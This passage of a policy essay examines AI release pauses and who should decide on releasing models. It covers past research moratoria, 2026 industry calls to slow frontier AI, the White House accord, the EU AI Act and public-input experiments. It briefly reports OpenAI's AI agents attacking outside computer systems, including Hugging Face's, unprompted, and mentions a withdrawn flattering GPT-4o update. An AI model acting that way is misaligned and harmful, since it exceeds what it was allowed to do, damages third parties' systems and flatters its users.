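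| US funding of gain-of-function research, October 2014 to December 2017 | Researchers with federal grants | Easy for the agency that paid them | A new procedure for reviewing proposals |
| European approval of new genetically modified crops, October 1998 to May 2004 | Seed companies that wanted to sell in the European Union | Easy, because each crop needed official approval | New rules on labelling and tracing |

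Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The American halt covered experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

The American and European halts worked because the US government could already refuse to pay for an experiment and European governments could already refuse to approve a crop. Paul Berg and ten other scientists had no such power when they published a letter in 1974 asking for the DNA halt. But few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those depended on public money and their colleagues' good opinion. An American company needed neither a public grant nor a licence to release a chatbot in 2022, and customers were waiting to use it.

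The halts also had gaps. The funding pause did not bind laboratories abroad or those that paid for their own work, and the National Institutes of Health eventually exempted 10 of the 21 affected projects. The area planted with modified crops worldwide almost tripled while Europe approved no new ones. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that Europe had delayed approvals without good reason.

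The DNA halt lasted only seven months, partly because the scientists faced the fairly narrow question of how to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory. The two halts that governments had to end lasted more than three years and more than five years. A six-month pause in a technology as general as language models would therefore probably last longer than planned, unless someone fixed the end date in advance.

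Each of these halts ended because somebody wrote a set of rules, even though some people still had concerns. Europeans still disagreed about modified crops in 2004, and virologists about gain-of-function research in 2017. A pause in releasing chatbots could have ended the same way, with a published test for bias, but not with general agreement that the bias was gone.

### The companies ask for a slowdown

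In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of their fear that AI systems that do AI research might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical tools and institutions to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools and institutions.

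The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, and Laura Weidinger, who had led the 2021 survey of language models' risks. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a situation much like the one in the payoff table, in which going slower would help but nobody was willing to stop alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, thought that a slowdown would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

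Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the signatories and published a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, without anyone's asking them to. The plan would slow improvement without halting training, in three steps:

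- Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators make violations visible, but they don't add a penalty to the payoff table, and an evaluator in one company's office can't stop another company from racing ahead. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. The second was harder because some forms of coordination were "legally challenging", as Amodei put it, and needed government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, so the companies' most obvious way out of the dilemma could be illegal.

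*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects rivals' replies, which show how differently they saw their own interests. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and said slower progress would be well worth it. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei and suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two before release, since they would have the expertise and a reason to find faults. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who also supported the plan's direction, had proposed an industry-funded standards body.

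Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces were enough. This view is plausible for faults that customers notice and pay to avoid. It is much weaker for harm to other people, such as the applicants a biased program rejects, because they don't buy the program.

A slowdown that keeps every company in its current place also benefits the leader most and gives its rivals more reason to cheat. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This helps explain why rivals might hesitate to act on Amodei's warning, even if the warning is true.

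Investors add to the pressure on companies to think short-term. Altman said in late September that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares until it could make safety decisions with confidence, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### Washington, Beijing and London

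TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep that lead. China's foreign ministry called the proposals fearmongering after Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same.

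If each government preferred a joint slowdown to winning alone, each would only need to believe that the other would slow down too. There are small signs that the United States and China both see some common danger. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But reporting an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so agreement on a hotline would be weak evidence that the two countries could agree on a pause.

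On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed that developers of the most powerful models should control and monitor them during training and use. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the checks on those controls: an internal team, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board of directors.

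The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Auditors may catch a company that breaks its promises, but the accord imposes no serious penalty for breaking them. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before its models attacked other organisations' computers, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. The limits of voluntary testing were also clear earlier that month, when, White notes, Anthropic, the company asking for more outside checks, did not submit its Claude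 Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

In November Britain proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which it wants to pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. None of these aims would limit training or set a condition for release, though the independent checks could become the basis for one.

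That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) himself called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation instead, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Such a law, if enforced, would supply the penalty that the accord lacks.

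### What was possible between 2020 and 2023

In the second half of 2020, OpenAI alone could have kept a model like GPT-3 from the public, since nobody else was known to have one as large. A release pause was easiest then, when the fewest people wanted one. By November 2022, a pause would have needed several companies to take part. By March 2023, when the open letter brought the idea to a wide public, people were already sharing Llama's files.

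Amodei now thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He may be right about those dangers, but his argument doesn't apply to bias or invented facts, which researchers could already measure.

The companies could probably have held their models back for some months in 2022. Google and Anthropic were already waiting, and OpenAI spent about six months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it. If OpenAI had also waited, it would have risked not being the first company with a popular chatbot, and the others would have had no obligation to keep waiting.

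A two-year delay would have required a law. Regulators can enforce such a law against a hosted chatbot. Italy's regulator got one blocked within a day, although some users got around the block. Even with such workarounds, a ban on releases in the United States and Europe would have removed most of the customers who made it worthwhile to release first. But it could have done little to stop people from downloading models from countries that refused to join.

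A law enforcing a pause probably would not have passed in 2022, judging by what happened in 2026. By 2026, company leaders were asking for a slowdown and AI agents had broken into outside systems, yet the US government settled for a voluntary accord. In 2022 there were fewer companies to restrain, but there was far less alarm, and most members of Congress had never used a chatbot.

However, Trump rejected a slowdown in the development of AI itself, for fear of losing the lead over China. A rule requiring companies to test chatbots for bias before releasing them to the public would have let them keep training stronger models. The companies would have lost some income and user feedback, but the country would have lost much less of its technical lead than under a slowdown in development. China began requiring approval for public chatbots in 2023, and its developers were still only about three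 months behind the leading American models in December 2026.

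## Who should have decided?

OpenAI alone decided to release ChatGPT in November 2022, without approval from any legislature or regulator. Helen Toner, who sat on the company's board at the time, said in 2024 that board members had learned of the launch from Twitter.

People on both sides of the pause debate objected to leaving this decision to technology companies. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its pause letter that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors rejected the letter but accepted that point. Murray, writing for the University of California in 2023, found the same disagreement and shared concern among computer scientists at its Irvine campus. Padhraic Smyth signed the letter and wanted to put the common good ahead of commercial interests. Sameer Singh refused to sign because the letter did not describe concrete dangers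 or plans, but he was just as worried about a few companies controlling the technology.

OpenAI wrote in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". By then, ChatGPT had been public for almost six months.

### Who could have made the decision

The best argument for letting companies decide when to release their models is that they know the models and can act quickly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, sooner than any legislature could have acted. But companies also earn money from releases and can keep their doubts private. An internal ethics board might help. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that such a board could oversee particular releases, though its influence would depend partly on whether its decisions were binding. A board can also do little about a launch it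 isn't told about, as Toner's account shows.

Users could decide through the market, by adopting a product or ignoring it. This respects people's judgment about their own lives, and nobody has to choose for everyone else. It fails when the product harms someone who is not a customer, such as an applicant whom a biased program rejects.

Regulators have the staff to study a product and the legal power to stop it, but they can act only within the laws they enforce. Italy's data protection authority could block ChatGPT over privacy, but had no general power to judge whether the chatbot was fair. In the United States, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission on 30 March 2023 to investigate OpenAI and suspend sales of large language models. The commission opened an investigation that summer, and ChatGPT stayed on sale. The federal government has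 since gone further at least once, suspending Anthropic's Mythos 5 after its launch, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

Legislators can write new laws, and voters can remove those legislators from office. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) wanted the public to decide in this way about the uses that matter most to people's lives. They suggested hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and government services as likely examples, and wanted the law to require developers to prove that products for such uses had certain properties. However, legislators are slow, companies lobby them, and a national parliament answers only to its own voters, even when people all over the world use the product.

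The people a model is likely to harm are often the first to recognise the harm, which is why "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls for developers to consult them. But it is hard to say who speaks for them. Disabled people, for example, might disagree about a chatbot that describes them in insulting terms but also makes forms easier to fill in. And if every affected group had a veto, hardly any models would be released.

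Finally, a government could choose ordinary citizens by lot, give them time and expert advice, and ask them to decide. They wouldn't have to please donors or win an election, but they would also have no mandate, and a small panel can easily leave out small groups. If organisers draw 40 people purely at random, there is a 67 percent chance (0.99⁴⁰) that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they first have to know which groups matter.

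### Two boards that would not have stopped ChatGPT

Bommasani and colleagues also proposed a neutral "staged release board". A developer that releases a model in steps normally chooses who gets early access, so it can favour friendly researchers. Those researchers may then keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear of losing access. An independent board would choose the researchers instead, and could include people from more disciplines and parts of society.

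A board that decided who could examine a model early would have improved the outside studies of GPT-2, whose partners OpenAI picked and negotiated with one by one. But the developer would still have decided whether and when to release the model.

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) made a more detailed proposal six months before ChatGPT's launch. A researcher would apply to study a model, and at least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would judge the application. A review board would then make a recommendation. The developer could overrule the board, but would have to do so publicly. Liang and colleagues thought the community should first settle how to make decisions, since no one could predict what later models would do.

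The proposal covered only research access and expressly left out products for the public. That was a sensible place to start in May 2022, when the dispute was mostly about which scientists could study which models. But it meant that one of the most careful plans for collective decisions about release did not cover ChatGPT, the release that mattered most, and neither board existed when OpenAI launched it.

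Bommasani and colleagues raised the broader question of when not to build a model at all. Developers often answer that somebody else will build it anyway, and probably worse, but Bommasani and colleagues replied that people are responsible for what they themselves make. They also recognised that one company's decision to build puts pressure on the rest, so refusing works only if the whole profession refuses. They found that AI had much weaker versions of the review boards and professional oaths that support doctors who refuse.

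### Asking the public how a model should behave

The companies did ask the public how models should behave, but not whether to release them. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making, each with at least 500 participants. It limited the experiments to models' behaviour partly because it could test a change by comparing two versions of a model. The results were not binding.

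Deciding how a chatbot talks about politicians is very different from deciding whether the public should have the chatbot. Someone who wanted it withheld could take part in the first decision and still see it released without being asked. The two decisions sometimes overlap, though. One of OpenAI's suggested questions was when, if ever, assistants should be allowed to give medical, financial or legal advice, and a ban on medical advice would have amounted to a pause for that use.

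OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that participants recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that most of the ten teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Such changes are manageable for a rule about a model's behaviour, which a company can revise, but they would be a worse problem for a vote on publishing the model's files, which nobody can take back.

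One team looked for rules that people of different parties could accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including those on vaccines, had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. A small group in each session still believed it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, but the majority outvoted them.

Anthropic went further in 2023 and trained a model on the public's answers. The company normally gives its models a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and the company uses these choices to train it further. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had 1,002 American adults propose principles and vote on one another's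 proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers cut the 1,127 submissions to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not satisfy.

To protect minorities, the researchers did not rank the statements by total votes. They sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted and scored each statement s by

P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

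where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B. Suppose everyone in A and 60 percent of B agree with a statement. Its overall support is about 86 percent, but its score is only 0.60, so it fails. If 86 percent of each group agree, the overall support is the same and the score is 0.74, so it passes.

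*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula softens majority rule for groups that vote differently, but not for people too few to form their own group. The survey company also could not supply data on race, so the researchers could not check whether their sample represented Black Americans, for example.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks information. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language. The public's model explained the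 evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other refused to answer.

It is encouraging that asking ordinary people apparently reduced bias without making the model less capable. But the result comes from one pair of models and one test of stereotypes, and Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether a model followed its constitution. The participants also had no say over release. Each principle was an instruction about which answer to choose, so none could have been a rule against releasing the model.

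OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample answers, and a program ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual content, or criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals, adopting some and rejecting others for reasons of principle or practicality. They never checked with the participants that the proposals matched what people had meant. OpenAI acknowledged that such a heavily automated process might not be legitimate enough.

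### Citizens chosen by lot

Citizens' assemblies are at least independent of the companies. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly chosen residents produced 20 proposals on privacy, transparency and human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In early 2024, weeks before the European Parliament's final debate on its AI law, Belgium had convened 60 people to describe a general vision for AI in Europe. Politicians were free to ignore both assemblies' results.

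Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes an assembly with a narrower task in Snohomish County, Washington. Over three weekends in spring 2026, 29 residents spent about 40 hours on recommendations for the county government's own use of AI. A county can act on such advice because it controls its own offices, but it has no control over what OpenAI sells.

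Others have proposed assemblies with wider authority. In June 2023 an article in Fortune proposed a global assembly to set the limits of AI and local ones to work out the policies. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a body that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments. This would protect it from rivalries between governments, but somebody would still have to enforce its decisions, and governments have the courts and the police. There is also little popular demand for a binding assembly so far. A British petition to hold one and enact all its recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

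### Polls and use

Opinion polls reach far more people, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In April 2023 the pollster YouGov told Americans that technology leaders had called for a pause because of profound risks, then asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent were in favour and 13 percent against. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording that spring, it found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against. In July the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters to choose between slowing AI down and speeding it up, and 72 percent chose slowing it down. In a Gallup survey two years later, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

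None of these questions mentioned taking away a chatbot that people already used. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited and, separately, whether they have ever used ChatGPT.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Have ever used ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 (December) | 38% | not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
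| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |

Concern jumped in the year after ChatGPT's launch and then stayed at about half the population, while the share who had used the chatbot nearly doubled. Defenders of early release could say that people's behaviour shows what they really want, but people can use a technology and still want it restricted. A driver may vote for a lower speed limit and still keep up with the traffic until the limit changes. A student may wish that nobody in the class had a chatbot, and use one because everybody else does.

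Using a chatbot shows that a person prefers having one to going without when others have one. It is good evidence that the person benefits, but it does not show that they would have voted for releasing chatbots. It also shows nothing about people who never use a chatbot, such as an artist whose pictures were used to train a model.

People's use of ChatGPT also could not have served as advance permission for its release. A survey that Huang and colleagues cite found that 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. About four in ten had not heard of it four months after its launch, so they could not have accepted its release by using it. Anthropic's experiment also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because the researchers had trouble with such people's answers in a pilot.

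### Laws that arrived after the product

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, and developers now have to document their general-purpose models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models have stricter duties, including testing for serious dangers. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, over 30 times as many as GPT-3's did.

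In 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable with a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which its Council approved on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that the amendments did not suspend the Act and that the rules for general-purpose models remain. The dates below come from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

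| Date | Months after ChatGPT's launch | What begins to apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | 32 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | 44 | Penalties and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | 48 | Marking of synthetic content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | 60 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring |

The rules that matter most for bias therefore come last, five years after the launch. One of the amendments may help in the meantime by letting companies process sensitive personal data, such as a person's ethnic origin, solely to detect and correct bias. Developers can hardly measure gaps between groups without such data.

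The amendments also give the EU's AI Office sole supervision of products built on a company's own general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. ChatGPT is such a product. Under the AI Act, at least, this should prevent the kind of dispute over jurisdiction that undid Italy's fine. But the Act does not require a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before its release, so the company still decides whether to launch it.

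In the United States, Congress has passed no comparable law. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair competition, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. They also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat.

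A court can make a company obey, which the public-input experiments could not. But it is an odd place to decide the future of a technology, because a judge hears the parties and applies the law, and doesn't have to weigh what pupils or patients outside the case would lose from a halt. The case would also do little about bias. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names biological weapons and cyberattacks in its headline, and a freeze on new models would leave the existing ones on sale.

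Swenson notes that the Democrats, who won back control of Congress that month, stress the need to regulate AI. If Congress acts, elected representatives will finally take up the question, four years after the launch. The White House accord and Britain's proposed compact also involve governments, but neither gives the public a vote.

### Slow decisions or none

Collective decisions can cause long delays. If OpenAI had waited for the AI Act's duties to apply, ChatGPT would have come out in August 2025, and people would have lost more than two years of whatever benefit it gave them. A vote also doesn't guarantee a good result. A majority may approve a hiring program that works badly for a small minority, or ban a chatbot that most people would have come to value.

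Consulting people can take just a few months. OpenAI gave its grant winners about 14 weeks to build a consultation process, try it on 500 people and report the results. The model behind ChatGPT finished its main training in early 2022, so the company could have run a similar exercise that year without delaying the launch.

Without such a process, the company's choice soon becomes the default. Schools and employers adapt to the product, and by the time a legislature debates it, a ban would take something away from millions of people. A late decision is therefore worth less than an early one, even if the legislators know much more by then.

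The public should have more say in a release when people can't avoid the product or no one can withdraw it. A company could reasonably decide on its own to launch a hosted chatbot if a regulator could suspend it. The case for asking the public first is much stronger for downloadable models and for programs that judge people who never agreed to use them.

Citizens chosen by lot would be poor judges of whether a test for bias was statistically sound, but they could decide how large a gap between two groups of applicants is tolerable, a question on which experts have no special authority. A government could give their decision some weight by letting developers depart from it only in public, the rule Liang and colleagues suggested for their review board.
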